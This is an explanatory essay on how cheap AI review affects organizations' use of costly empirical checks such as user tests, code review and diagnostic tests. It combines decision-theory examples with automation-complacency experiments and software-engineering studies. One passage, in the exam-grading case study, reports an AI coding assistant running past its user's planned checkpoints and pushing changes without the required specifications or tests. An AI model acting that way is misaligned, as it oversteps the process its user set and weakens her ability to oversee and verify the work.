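# How Cheap AI Review Affects Organizations' Use of Costly Empirical Checks

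## AI review, empirical checks and the question of displacement

Organizations evaluate their work by judging it and by measuring it. For example, an experienced designer can predict where shoppers will struggle with a web page, and a user test can record where they do. AI models can now judge designs, code changes, medical scans and company accounts in minutes and for almost nothing, but measurement still takes time and money. Researchers in economics, psychology, software engineering and medicine have begun to ask whether cheap AI review leads organizations to measure less, and whether anyone is worse off when it does.

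An online shop that has built a new checkout page can have an expert review it or test it with users. Baymard, a company that studies and audits shopping sites, says in *The Definitive Guide to Ecommerce UX Research & Audits* that an expert can typically review a checkout flow in a day. A moderated user test, in which a researcher watches people attempt a purchase, typically takes two to three weeks from briefing to findings. An AI tool cuts the review to minutes. If the tool passes the page, the team can launch it or hold it back for a user test.

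The user test is an empirical check, meaning an observation of the real outcome in question, in this case people trying to pay. Examples from other fields are a pathologist's look at tissue under a microscope, a count of the stock in a warehouse, and a record of how software behaves in service. An AI review is an AI model's judgment on whether something is right, made before an empirical check or in place of one. Ground truth, called the reference standard in medicine, is the result of the best available empirical check, and people score other judgments against it. Which check is best depends on the question. Watching five shoppers is a good way to learn why people get stuck at the payment step. To learn whether the new page sells more than the old one, the shop would do better to send half its visitors to each and compare sales. Displacement occurs when the availability of AI review leads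 people to do fewer or less thorough empirical checks.

An expert's opinion is also costly, which makes it easy to mistake for ground truth. Baymard sells a tool that scans a shop's pages and evaluates them at once against 346 design guidelines. Holst (2025), in *AI Heuristic UX Evaluations with a 95% Accuracy Rate (Human-Level Accuracy)*, reports that the company got the 95% figure by having its auditors assess 79 websites from the same screenshots as the tool, then comparing the two sets of results line by line. This cost more than $100,000, but it measured only the tool's agreement with experts and involved no shoppers. The experts' guidelines are based on more than 200,000 hours of research with users, so their opinion does reflect some older evidence about other sites. But if a guideline is wrong for a particular page, the auditor and the tool will make the same mistake, and their agreement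 will count as a success in the comparison.

### From a verdict to a missing test

Before an AI review can displace a user test, the AI must give a verdict on the page, the verdict must change what the team believes about it, and someone must decide whether to run the test. The record then contains the AI's verdict and, if the team ran the test, its result. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) models most of this sequence mathematically. Its decision maker starts with a belief about the state of the world, revises it after receiving AI advice, chooses how much more information to acquire, and acts. The model ends there and so leaves out the record, which people in an organization will later use to judge how far they can trust the AI.

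People can skip a check for reasons that have little to do with what they believe. *When Code Gets Cheap, Evaluation Gets Scarce* (Weber, Zimmermann and Franceschetti, 2026) distinguishes checks that are missing because they take too many resources from checks that are missing because nobody asked for them. In its case study, a developer built an exam-grading application with an AI coding assistant, writing none of the code by hand. She was also the teacher who would use the application, so she could give an expert opinion on any result with almost no effort. Yet on one day early in the project, the assistant continued past the checkpoints she had planned without stopping. Of that day's 39 commits (saved changes to the code), five had the written specification the process required, and eight revisions of the interface went out without a test. Nobody noticed the missing checks until afterwards,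 and she had never judged them too demanding to run. Once a technical block kept the assistant from changing the main version of the code directly, 26 of 27 code changes had a test.

The remedy for skipped user tests depends on why teams skip them. A cheaper test may help a team that cannot afford the current one, but it will do little for a team that can launch before anyone asks whether to test.

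### Inspection, review and measurement

A team may lose close inspection, human reviews, or measurements of the outcome. Studies of "less checking" have looked at all three, and a finding about one is weak evidence about the others.

Close inspection can decline even when every formal step stays in place. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people with at least basic Python six small programming tasks each, to complete with an AI coding agent. In two of the six, the agent's code contained a defect that the study's automatic checks did not catch. The researchers had told participants that those checks covered only basic functionality. Across the 71 such tasks with a usable outcome, participants missed the defect in 43, and in 34 of those 43 they rated their confidence in the solution at four or five out of five. They spent an average of 5.8 minutes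 on the tasks where they missed the defect and 10.8 minutes on those where they caught it. A company's records would show all of this code as looked at and accepted by a person. However, the study had no group working without an AI, so it does not show how much more closely the same people would have read code from another source.

When AI reviews code, some changes can go without any human review. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a software company whose chief technology officer had set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output with AI. Their data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, which are code changes submitted for review before merging. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share with a written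 comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to about 21%, while the share approved without comment stayed at about half.

Those figures do not show whether the company knew less about how well its software worked. Nor do they show that the lost reviews had been useless, although the share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. He and colleagues counted reviews, which are opinions about code, and did not track defects or failures in service. They say that reversals and merge rates miss defects, incidents and the long-term maintainability of the code. The company may have tested its running software more than before, less, or the same amount.

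The exam-grading project had the opposite pattern, with no line-by-line human code review but regular empirical checks. The developer ran each change on real data and looked at the results, which revealed problems that the automated tests had missed. A document preview failed because the browser blocked it. Another feature returned nothing because the language model's answer had exceeded its length limit, which the tests could not catch because they used a stand-in for the model. In the most serious case, edits to one exam appeared in a different exam. Several hundred tests had passed despite this fault, and a person looking at the screen found it. A count of human code reviews would be zero for this project, although its developer observed real outcomes more regularly than many teams with full review. The evidence is one developer's account of her own work, so it shows only that this combination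 is possible.

Displacement is also a claim about cause, so low rates of checking are not enough to establish it. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) analyzed 527 accounts in which scientists who program described one task they had given to an AI tool and how they had checked the result. Just over half mentioned running the code. Automated tests appeared in 3% of the accounts and review by another person in 2%. These shares are small for work that may end up in published findings, but the study surveyed people only once, in the summer of 2025, so it cannot show whether AI tools reduced checking. Earlier research had already found that formal testing was rare in scientific software, so there may have been little checking to reduce.

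Detecting a fall requires data on the same teams before and after AI review arrived, or on similar teams with and without it. The study by He and colleagues has before-and-after data, but the cause is still uncertain because the number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the pool of reviewers grew 1.5-fold. Some human reviews may have been skipped because an AI review looked good enough, and others because AI had produced more code than the reviewers had time to read. Only the first is displacement as defined above.

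### When losing a check does harm

An organization can gain by checking less. Suppose the shop has changed only the color of a footer, the AI tool has a good record on such changes, and the team can undo the change within an hour. A two-week user test would then cost more than it could bring in, so the team should skip it. Economists call the benefit of a test the value of information, meaning the expected improvement in a decision from learning the test's result before deciding. Displacement is efficient when the lost check was worth less than it would have cost, and harmful when it was worth more.

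Before their experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI, who said they checked its output less when the stakes were low, when time was short, or when the tool had done well so far. One would not use AI output directly on high-value work but accepted it readily elsewhere. Others chose less deliberately. One said that when busy, "I might not even realize that I am doing it mindlessly." Because the check is skipped in both cases, an observer cannot tell from the behavior alone whether skipping it was sensible.

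One common source of harm is that the person who saves time or money by skipping a check does not bear the consequences of the error. The manager who cancels the user test gains two weeks on the schedule. If the page turns out to confuse people, the shop loses sales and shoppers waste their time, but the manager may never receive a complaint, since people who cannot work a checkout mostly just leave. Details that look trivial can greatly affect sales. Holst mentions a US sports retailer that gained $10 million in annual sales by repeating its "Place Order" button at the top of a page. Baymard sells research and audits, so it has an incentive to choose striking examples, but the general point is hard to dispute. A check may also be worth more than the single decision it informs, because without the results a team cannot tell whether its AI reviews are right.

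Harm can also come from misplaced trust, and research on automation has two established terms for it. Automation complacency is checking an automated system less often than its reliability and the stakes warrant. Automation bias is following an automated system's wrong advice, or missing a problem because the system did not flag it. Researchers had mostly treated the two separately, but Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed studies of both and proposed that how people allocate their attention explains both. They found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and their manual work competes with the automated task for attention. Experiments have since measured how much less people check under such conditions.

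Following wrong advice is an error of commission. For example, a team might replace the small preview pictures on its product pages with dots because an AI tool recommends the tidier look. Holst reports that a very large US retailer raised the share of visitors who bought by 1% when it replaced dots with preview pictures. Missing a problem that the AI did not flag is an error of omission. An AI review of a checkout page might not flag the postcode field, so nobody tests a foreign postcode, and customers abroad find that they cannot order. Van Zyl (2026), in *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, applies both terms to clinicians and notes that a clinician can make a commission error even when they have information that contradicts the advice.

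Most of the older evidence on these errors comes from non-AI systems in settings such as aviation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds evidence of automation bias with AI too, including in medical diagnosis, and adds that its size and persistence appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. An error rate measured in one setting is therefore a poor guide to the rate in another.

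Neither term means the same thing as displacement. Complacency means checking too little, whereas displacement may be an improvement. A shop that has never tested its checkout pages, and sees no reason to start now that an AI approves them, may well be complacent, but it had no tests for the AI review to displace.

AI advice can lead to worse decisions even when no one misjudges the AI. The decision maker in Chen and colleagues' model reads the advice correctly and buys further information only when it is worth the cost to her. They prove that AI advice never lowers the average quality of her final decisions when a question has two possible answers, such as whether a page works, but that it can when there are three. In their example, a doctor is deciding on a treatment that helps severely ill patients a great deal, helps low-risk patients a little, and harms a third group. Without advice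 she would order a diagnostic test, but the advice may make her sure enough to skip it, even though it would have given her useful information. Chen and colleagues leave the cost of testing out of their measure of decision quality because, they argue, whoever judges the decision often neither bears nor sees that cost. Each test the doctor skips is not worth its cost to her, yet her treatment decisions are worse on average than they would have been without the AI.

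## When a cheap verdict makes a costly test not worth buying

A test is worth buying if it improves a decision by more than it costs, and a free verdict beforehand can reduce that improvement. Suppose that launching the new checkout page gains the shop 100 (say, in thousands of dollars) if shoppers can use it and loses 100 if they can't, while keeping the old page changes nothing. Based on similar pages, the team estimates a 0.6 probability that shoppers can use this one. A user test costs 15 and, for simplicity, is always right.

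Without a test, the team should launch, because launching gains 100 with probability 0.6 and loses 100 with probability 0.4, an average gain of 20. With a test, the team launches only if the page works, so it gains 100 with probability 0.6 and otherwise nothing, an average gain of 60. The value of information is the difference, 40. Since the test costs only 15, the team buys it, and its average gain after paying for the test is 45. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) calls this kind of value instrumental, because it depends on the decision at hand. The same test would be worth nothing to a team that had already committed to launching whatever the result.

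The test's value also depends on how sure the team already is. If p is the probability that the page works, the team earns on average the larger of 0 and 200p − 100 without a test, and 100p with one. The test is worth the difference, which is 100 times the smaller of p and 1 − p. The smaller of the two is the probability that the team would choose wrongly without the test, and 100 is what a wrong choice costs. *Persuasion under the Threat of Verification* (Lukyanov and Safaryan, 2025) derives a more general version of this formula for people who can pay to verify a claim before acting on it, in which the two possible errors may differ in cost.

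| Probability that the page works | Average payoff without a test | Average payoff with a test, before its cost | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| 0.6 | 20 | 60 | 40 |
| 0.7 | 40 | 70 | 30 |
| 0.75 | 50 | 75 | 25 |
| 0.9 | 80 | 90 | 10 |

At a price of 15, the test is worth buying when the probability lies between 0.15 and 0.85.

### A reliable verdict

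Now suppose the shop adds a free AI review that is calibrated, meaning its stated probabilities match how often it is right. It passes 62.5% of pages. Of those, 90% work, compared with 10% of the pages it fails. After either verdict, a user test is worth only 10, so the team stops testing, launches the pages that pass and drops the rest.

Over 800 such pages, the tool passes 500, of which 50 don't work, and fails 300, of which 30 would have worked. Those 80 mistakes cost 8,000 in total, at 100 each. User tests would have prevented all of them, but would have cost 12,000. When the tool replaces the tests, decision quality, meaning the average payoff per page before the cost of testing, falls from 60 to 50, but net value per page rises from 45 to 50. Displacement is efficient here, even though the shop now launches some broken pages, which it didn't do before.

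A free verdict of this kind cannot leave the shop worse off on average, because the shop could always ignore it, test every page and net 45 as before. It stops testing only if it expects to do better. This holds if whoever decides on the test pays for it, receives all of its benefit and knows how reliable the verdict is, and if the shop would have learned nothing about later pages from the results.

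### When one group pays and another benefits

Often the team that pays for a test receives only part of the benefit. Suppose the checkout team pays for the entire user test, but half of any gain or loss from the launch falls on other departments. For the team, a launch is worth plus or minus 50, and a test is worth half the amount in the table. Before the AI review arrives, the test is worth 20 to the team, more than its price of 15. The team tests and nets 15, and the organization as a whole, including the team, nets 45.

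Suppose the team now has a weaker tool that is still calibrated. It passes 70% of pages, and 75% of those work. Of the pages it fails, 25% would have worked. After either verdict, a test is worth only 12.5 to the team, so the team stops testing. Its average rises from 15 to 17.5, but the other departments lose 12.5. The organization's average falls from 45 to 35 because a test was still worth 25 to the organization as a whole.

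The team wants a test when the probability that the page works is between 0.3 and 0.7, and the organization wants one when it is between 0.15 and 0.85. Before AI review the probability is 0.6, so both want the test and their different interests have no effect. The AI's verdict moves the probability to 0.75 or 0.25, and in either case the organization still wants the test but the team doesn't. An organization with a long record of adequate testing could easily conclude that its teams have good enough incentives to test, and learn that they don't only after it introduces AI review.

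Making the tool more accurate can at first leave the organization worse off. Suppose the tool's passes and fails are equally reliable, and define its accuracy as the share of its verdicts that are right. Below an accuracy of 0.7, the team keeps testing and the organization still nets 45 on average. At 0.7 the team stops testing, and the average drops to 30. The average then rises with accuracy, returning to 45 at 0.85 and reaching 59 at 0.99. In this example, tools with an accuracy from 0.7 up to 0.85 are harmful because they are accurate enough to stop the team from testing but too inaccurate to replace the test. A team that bore all the consequences of the launch would keep testing until accuracy reached 0.85, so the tool would never leave the organization worse off.

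Splitting the cost the same way as the benefit would also solve the problem. If the other departments paid half the price of the test, the team would pay 7.5 for something worth 12.5 to it, and would keep testing. Cost sharing is harder to arrange when the losses fall on people outside the organization, such as shoppers who give up on a purchase.

### When the team overrates the verdict

Suppose instead that the team bears all the costs and receives all the benefits, but believes that 90% of the pages the tool passes work when only 70% do. It values testing a passed page at 10, so it skips the test, which costs 15 but is worth 30. Launching a passed page untested brings in 40 on average. Testing it first would bring in an average of 70 less the cost of 15, or 55.

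Even careful teams can make this mistake. For example, a tool might pass 90% of the pages that work and 10% of those that don't. If the team tries it out on routine pages, half of which work, 90% of the passed pages will work. If the team then uses it on ambitious redesigns, only a fifth of which work, that figure drops to 69%, even though the tool's error rates haven't changed. A team that has stopped testing won't see the drop.

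In this example, underrating the tool is a smaller mistake than overrating it. A team that believes 70% of passed pages work when the true figure is 90% pays 15 for a test worth 10, and loses 5. An unnecessary test wastes at most its price of 15, while skipping a needed test can lose as much as 35, since a test is worth 50 when the page is equally likely to work or fail. Skipping would make more sense if tests cost more or mistakes cost less.

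The team needs to know only whether more than 85% of the pages that pass will work for shoppers, not the tool's exact reliability. Baymard's 95% accuracy figure measures agreement with expert auditors, so it does not show this.

### Decisions with more than two possible answers

So far we have considered only two cases, a page that works and one that does not. The doctor in Chen and colleagues' example sees three kinds of patient, and her decisions can get worse for reasons that do not arise with two.

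In the model, the decision maker can buy a test of any kind and any precision. Its price depends on how much it reduces her uncertainty on average. The results hold for a wide class of uncertainty measures, including the standard Shannon entropy, which is zero when one answer is certain and highest when all are equally likely.

To find out whether advice improves a decision-maker's choices, Chen and colleagues calculate how good her decisions would be from every possible starting belief, after she buys her preferred test and acts on the result. If the question has two possible answers, plotting decision quality against starting belief gives a curve. Advice moves her from her original belief to one of several new ones, whose average, weighted by how likely each is, equals the original. So advice helps if the average height of the curve at the new beliefs, with the same weights, is greater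 than its height at the original belief.

If the curve is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points never runs below it, no advice can lower average decision quality, whatever the starting belief. If it is not convex, advice with only two possible messages can lower average quality for some starting belief. The same criterion applies when there are more than two answers, but the curve becomes a surface.

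The curve is always convex when there are two possible answers. Suppose the decision maker's best plan, from any belief between 0.2 and 0.8, is to investigate until her belief reaches 0.2 or 0.8. If advice moves her from 0.5 to 0.7, she still investigates until she reaches 0.2 or 0.8. If it moves her to 0.9, she stops, but she is already surer than her own investigation would have made her. In both cases she ends up at least as well informed as she would have been without the advice.

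Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt (2024), in *Human and Machine*, had already reached this conclusion for a simpler problem with two answers and two actions. In their model, a machine gives a person with limited attention information that is accurate but sometimes incomplete, and that takes no effort to process. The person's overall accuracy always improves, but some kinds of error, such as false positives, can become more common. An employer that minds those errors more than its staff do could therefore be worse off despite the higher accuracy.

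In the launch example, the page either works or does not, yet the reliable tool lowers decision quality from 60 to 50. This is consistent with the two-answer guarantee because the example's user test has a fixed price. In Chen and colleagues' model, a given test generally gets cheaper as the decision maker becomes more confident, because there is less uncertainty left to remove. If the user test followed this rule and cost 62.5 × p × (1 − p), its price would still be 15 when p is 0.6, but would fall to about 5.6 after a verdict of 0.9 or 0.1. The test would then be worth 10, so the team would keep buying it and decision quality would stay at 60.

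Some real tests do cost less when the team is already nearly sure of the result. A team that recruits shoppers one at a time, and stops once it is sure enough, will then usually need fewer of them. But a user test with a fixed number of sessions, or a full count of a warehouse, costs the same whatever the team expects to find. The guarantee therefore applies better to an expert who is deciding how long to study a case than to a manager who is deciding whether to order a test at a set price. The manager may accept a verdict of 0.9 in place of a test that would have given certainty.

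### Useful findings that no longer justify a test

With three possible answers, decision quality can fall even if tests get cheaper as the decision-maker becomes more confident. In Chen and colleagues' treatment example, 10% of patients are severely ill and gain 3 from treatment, 30% are low-risk and gain 1, and 60% lose 3. Patients left untreated gain 0. Without advice, the doctor buys a fairly informative test and then treats about 86% of the severely ill patients, 44% of the low-risk patients and 1% of those the treatment harms. Decision quality is 0.364 per patient and testing costs 0.244, leaving a net value of 0.120.

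An AI tool then identifies every severely ill patient without error, and the doctor treats them all, for a value of 0.300. The treatment would harm two-thirds of the remaining patients, and testing to find the others would cost more than it gained, so she stops testing and treats none of them. Decision quality falls by 17.6%, from 0.364 to 0.300, while her net value rises from 0.120 to 0.300. Decision quality gains 0.043 because she treats the severely ill patients she used to miss, and 0.026 because she no longer treats patients whom the treatment harms, but it loses 0.133 because she leaves the low-risk patients untreated.

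Her original test found the severely ill patients, which accounted for most of its value, and also found many of the low-risk ones. Once the AI finds the severely ill patients for free, finding the low-risk ones isn't valuable enough to justify the cost of the test. The same thing could happen to a shop that tests its checkout mainly to see whether customers can pay, and in the process learns that they misread the delivery date. If an AI review settles the question about payment, the shop may skip the test and never learn that customers misread the date.

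If uncertainty is measured with Shannon entropy, advice never lowers the decision maker's own net value. Chen and colleagues also construct a case, with a different measure and different starting probabilities, in which decision quality falls by 22.5% and net value by 21.1%. Net value can fall only if the advice makes tests more expensive on average, since otherwise the decision maker could buy the same test as before and do no worse. It therefore cannot fall when the test has a fixed price.

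### Attention spread over less important questions

Advice can also make decisions worse while testing continues. Chen and colleagues call this attention dilution and give the example of a person sorting cases into four categories. Sorting a case correctly earns 30 if it belongs to one of the three serious categories and 5 if it is routine. At the outset, 62% of cases are routine and the rest are split evenly among the serious categories. Because investigating takes a lot of effort, the person never labels a case routine and spends all her effort on telling the serious categories apart.

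An AI tool then tells her whether a case is more or less likely than usual to be routine. Four times out of five it raises the probability to 70%, and she now labels most of those cases routine and looks less hard for the serious ones. Her spending on investigation falls by 46% and her net value rises, but decision quality drops by 0.6%, from 4.594 to 4.567. The loss is small, so the example shows that dilution can happen, but not that it is likely to be large. Dilution also requires some categories to matter more than others. Chen and colleagues prove that, if the cost of investigating follows Shannon entropy, advice cannot lower the quality of this kind of sorting when every category carries the same reward or when there are only three categories.

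### Better advice, worse decisions

More informative advice may not prevent these losses. Economists usually compare information by the Blackwell order. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* explains that one signal is more informative than another in this order if it is more useful for every decision problem. Chen and colleagues prove that wherever harmful advice exists, some way of making advice steadily more informative in this sense first lowers decision quality and then raises it.

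In the treatment example, the tool at first gives no information. As it identifies the severely ill patients in a growing share of cases, average decision quality falls from 0.364 to 0.300, because the doctor less often uses a test that is more informative than the tool. As the tool then reveals the full diagnosis in a growing share of cases, quality rises to 0.600, the highest achievable.

Decision quality dips similarly in the launch example when the team bears all the consequences. It is 60 while the team tests, drops to 45 when the tool's accuracy reaches 0.85 and testing stops, and recovers to 59 at an accuracy of 0.99. Net value stays at 45 until testing stops, then rises. A team that tracked only broken launches would therefore think the tool had done harm, even though its net value never fell.

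Making advice easier to understand can worsen decisions, just as making it more informative can. Chen and colleagues extend the model so that interpreting the advice takes effort too. In a numerical example, decision quality is 3.71 when the advice takes so much effort to interpret that the decision maker ignores it, and 3.47 when interpreting it takes no effort. The lowest quality they report, 3.45, occurs at a level of effort between these two, where she takes in only part of the advice but enough to discourage her from investigating for herself.

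### Why small tests go first

A confident AI verdict can make a small test worthless while a thorough test still has some value. Suppose the checkout team can also run a quick test with a few colleagues, which gives the right answer 80% of the time. At the original probability of 0.6, this test is worth 20, because a bad result would stop the launch. Once the AI verdict raises the probability to 0.9, a bad result would lower it only to 0.69. The team would launch anyway, so the quick test is worth nothing, while the full user test is still worth 10. Making a user test smaller and cheaper may therefore not be enough to get teams to run it again.

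In *Does Free Information Provision Crowd Out Costly Information Acquisition?*, Aycinena, Elbittar and colleagues studied this problem in theory and in the laboratory. They start from Radner and Stiglitz's 1984 observation that a very small amount of information is almost always worth nothing, because it will not change what a person does unless that person is exactly undecided. Aycinena and colleagues add that a promise of more free information later can give small purchases value, because the two together might change the decision.

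In their experiment, 156 undergraduates in Guatemala and the United States guessed whether a jar was red or blue. Each jar held 100 balls, 60 of them in the jar's color. Participants saw four randomly drawn balls for free and could pay to see up to five more. Some saw all the free balls before deciding how many to buy, some saw two before and two after, and some saw all four after.

A participant who has seen three red balls and one blue, with no more free ones to come, must buy at least three more to have any chance of changing her guess. A participant who has seen two red balls, with two more free ones to come, is also about 69% confident that the jar is red, but a single extra ball could change her guess. As the theory predicted, participants who expected further free balls bought more if their early draws favored one color and less if those draws were evenly split. Aycinena and colleagues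 note that, in their theory, the extra purchases do not improve the final guesses on average.

The order of events matters for a team reading an AI review for the same reason it matters for a student guessing the color of a jar, although their situations differ. A few sessions with users may have no chance of overturning a verdict the AI has already given, but if the team holds them before the AI review, even a small result could change the final decision.

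### How free information can increase testing

As Lukyanov and Safaryan summarize Cheng's *Deterrence, Diversion, and Encouragement* (2023), free information can deter costly learning, divert it or encourage it. The launch team that stops testing is deterred, while the person sorting cases diverts some of her effort from the serious categories to the routine one.

An AI review can encourage testing when people would not otherwise have tested. Suppose the shop is planning a minor change that has a 0.9 probability of working. A user test is worth 10 and costs 15, so without a review the team would launch untested, for an average gain of 80. A calibrated AI review gives a warning on one such change in five. The probability of working falls to 0.6 for changes with a warning and rises to 0.975 for the others. After a warning the test is worth 40, so the team runs it. The team now tests a fifth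 of these changes instead of none, and its average net gain rises from 80 to 85.

AI review can therefore lead to more or fewer tests, depending partly on what the team did before. In this example, the AI's verdict can only reduce the number of tests if the team used to test every page of a certain type, and can only increase it if the team used to test none. A company that introduces AI review for both types could end up testing fewer risky pages and more routine ones, with little change in the total.

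People may also work harder after receiving free information. Boyacı and colleagues find that accurate input from a machine can lead a person to put in more effort when her attention is most limited, for instance by time pressure or multitasking. Free results can also make the next step of research more worthwhile. *Overabundant Information and Learning Traps* (2018) gives the example of researchers studying depression, who may prefer existing methods to working on a new imaging technology. Once low-resolution brain scans are common, improving the technology becomes more valuable, and even researchers who think only of the short term may work on it.

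More checking does not guarantee better-informed decisions. Lukyanov and Safaryan model a sender, such as a firm, that wants its audience to accept a product and pays to provide evidence about it. If the audience can verify the firm's claims more cheaply, the firm may provide less evidence. At some cost levels, the audience then checks more often but ends up knowing less and making worse decisions, because the extra checks do not make up for the evidence the firm no longer provides.

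AI can also increase the demand for tests by producing more ideas to test. If ideas become easier to generate while testing stays slow, testing becomes the bottleneck. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), based on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, calls validating the coming wave of AI-generated ideas the biggest question for science funders and policymakers.

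A backlog of untested ideas can grow even as the number of tests rises. Suppose AI helps the checkout team design ten new pages instead of one, each with a 0.6 probability of working. All ten are worth testing at a price of 15, but the shop's only researcher has time to test two. The share of pages tested falls from 100% to 20%, even though the team runs twice as many tests and no AI verdict has replaced a test.

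The shortage also makes each AI verdict more likely to displace a test. The researcher has only two slots, so testing one page now means giving up a test worth 40 on another. If an AI review raises a page's probability of working to 0.75, testing that page is worth only 25. That would have justified the test when the team had a single page to launch, but now the slot should go to a page with a probability of 0.6, where a test is worth 40.

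## Experiments on how much people check after a machine has checked

People who get a reliable verdict for free have a reason to check less. Experiments can show whether they do, and whether they cut back by a sensible amount. In the usual design, a machine gives a verdict, participants can look at the underlying evidence before they act, and researchers record how much evidence they look at and how often they end up right. Psychologists studying aviation ran some of the earliest of these experiments, decades before language models could review work.

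### Missed failures in flight simulators

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. Participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. They also had to notice the malfunctions that the routine missed. The routine's reliability, the share of malfunctions it detected, stayed constant for some participants and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

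After about 20 minutes, participants with a constant routine caught substantially fewer of its failures than participants with a changing one. When watching the systems was the only task, people caught failures very efficiently and the routine's reliability made no difference. They could spot the failures, but did so less when other work needed their attention. A code reviewer with a long queue is more like the participants who had other work to do.

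Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes an experiment in which Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick put 80 student volunteers in a basic flight simulator, half with an automated aid and half with only the flight instruments. The aid sometimes failed to announce an event or recommended the wrong action, although the instruments showed what was happening. In these cases, the volunteers with the aid responded correctly far less often than those who relied on the instruments alone. The unaided group's results show that the events were easy enough to notice for someone reading the instruments.

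### How much checking is enough

Both experiments counted missed failures. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki, who study how people supervise automated systems, objected in 2000 that a missed failure does not prove complacency. Every glance at a reliable system takes time away from steering, so someone who divides their attention as well as possible will still miss a failure now and then. On their view, people are complacent only if they look less often than an ideal observer would, so a researcher has to work out how often that observer would look and compare that with how often people do.

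*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* presents a model for judging how well people divide their attention among tasks in a simulated flight, where one task is automated. The model assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention. When its developers applied it to data from an earlier experiment, they found that participants with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than they should have, but became more efficient over time. If trust in the automation had been making them careless, their monitoring would be expected to become less efficient, so the developers concluded that the pattern did not fit an explanation based on complacency.

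In that model, the best strategy did not depend on how reliable the automation was. In the checkout example, however, the tool's reliability determined whether a user test was worth running. The optimal rate of checking for one task may therefore be no guide to the optimal rate for another.

### Counting the evidence people open

Researchers at the Berlin Institute of Technology built a task in which participants supervise a simulated life-support system in a space capsule. When something breaks, an alarm goes off and an automated aid offers a diagnosis, which the participant can accept at once or check first. The system's readings stay hidden until the participant clicks on them, and then appear for ten seconds, so the task records every reading the participant looks at. For each fault, the researchers worked out which readings a person would need to confirm the diagnosis beyond doubt.

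Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, credit Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) with first measuring complacency in this way. In that study, 21% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis from the aid, and in a related study 75% did. Most of those who followed it had not opened everything they needed to check it. Participants who had seen the aid fail during training checked more thoroughly than those who had not.

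People who see an automated aid fail may become wary only of that kind of failure. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained 24 participants, some of whom saw the aid miss faults while the rest only heard that it might. Those who had seen the misses watched more carefully for faults that triggered no alarm and overlooked fewer of them, but they were just as ready as the others to accept a wrong diagnosis. Likewise, a team whose AI tool once overlooked a broken payment button might start looking for problems the tool hasn't flagged but still accept its recommendations unchecked.

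In a 2012 experiment, Manzey and colleagues trained 56 engineering students and divided them into four groups of 14. One group worked without an aid. The other three had aids that gave the same diagnoses but did different amounts of the repair work. The researchers told these participants that the aid was highly but not perfectly reliable and warned them to check each diagnosis. The aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly before getting one wrong.

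During the 18 correct diagnoses, participants opened 93.5% of the readings they needed. This share did not fall over time, although they did cut back on relevant readings that were not strictly necessary. They also checked less when checking took more work. They completed 97.6% of the necessary steps when a fault required only two readings, and 91.1% when they also had to intervene in the system to tell two possible causes apart. With the most automated aid, participants usually opened the readings for these faults but skipped the intervention.

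Of the 42 participants with an aid, 18 accepted its wrong diagnosis, while 13 of the 14 without an aid diagnosed the same fault correctly. Yet 11 of those 18 had opened every reading that contradicted the diagnosis. They had spent no longer than usual on each reading, while participants who caught the error had slowed down. Manzey and colleagues think some people who follow wrong advice see the contradictory evidence and discount it, while others look at it without taking it in.

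Counting checks would not have revealed most of these errors. An organization could have the same trouble with a user test run after an AI review has passed a page. The team pays for the test and the recordings show the shoppers' difficulties, but whoever skims them may overlook those difficulties because they already believe the page works.

The aid still helped overall. Participants with an aid diagnosed nearly all the ordinary faults correctly, compared with about 91% for those without one. Even counting the wrong diagnosis, participants with an aid were right about 98% of the time.

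The Berlin experiments answer only part of Moray and Inagaki's objection. They compare what people looked at with a standard, but that standard is complete verification. Participants also had to log carbon dioxide levels every minute and respond to a signal. Skipping a reading to keep up with these tasks may have been sensible, but the measure would still count it as incomplete checking.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes from research up to 2010 that simple practice does not overcome complacency, that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias, and that experts are prone to both.

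### Recruiters with better and worse AI

If people check less as a machine improves, a better machine could lead to worse decisions. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* presents a simple model of this and tests it on recruiters. In the model, an AI scores a job candidate, and the recruiter either follows the score or examines the candidate, which always reveals whether the candidate is good. Examining a candidate has a fixed cost, C, expressed as a fraction of the value of a correct decision. The recruiter does it only when, given the score, the probability that the candidate is good is between C and 1 − C.

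Suppose that half the candidates are good and C is 0.2. The model then gives these results:

| Accuracy of the AI alone | Candidates the recruiter examines | Final decisions that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (no information) | 100% | 100% |
| 65% | 90% | 98.6% |
| 75% | 60% | 96.0% |
| 94% | 12% | 97.8% |

As the AI improves, accuracy first falls and then recovers, but the recruiter's average payoff after subtracting effort rises at every step, from 0.80 with an uninformative AI to 0.95 with the best one in the table. As with the shop's fixed-price user test, lower accuracy does not necessarily mean that anyone has chosen badly.

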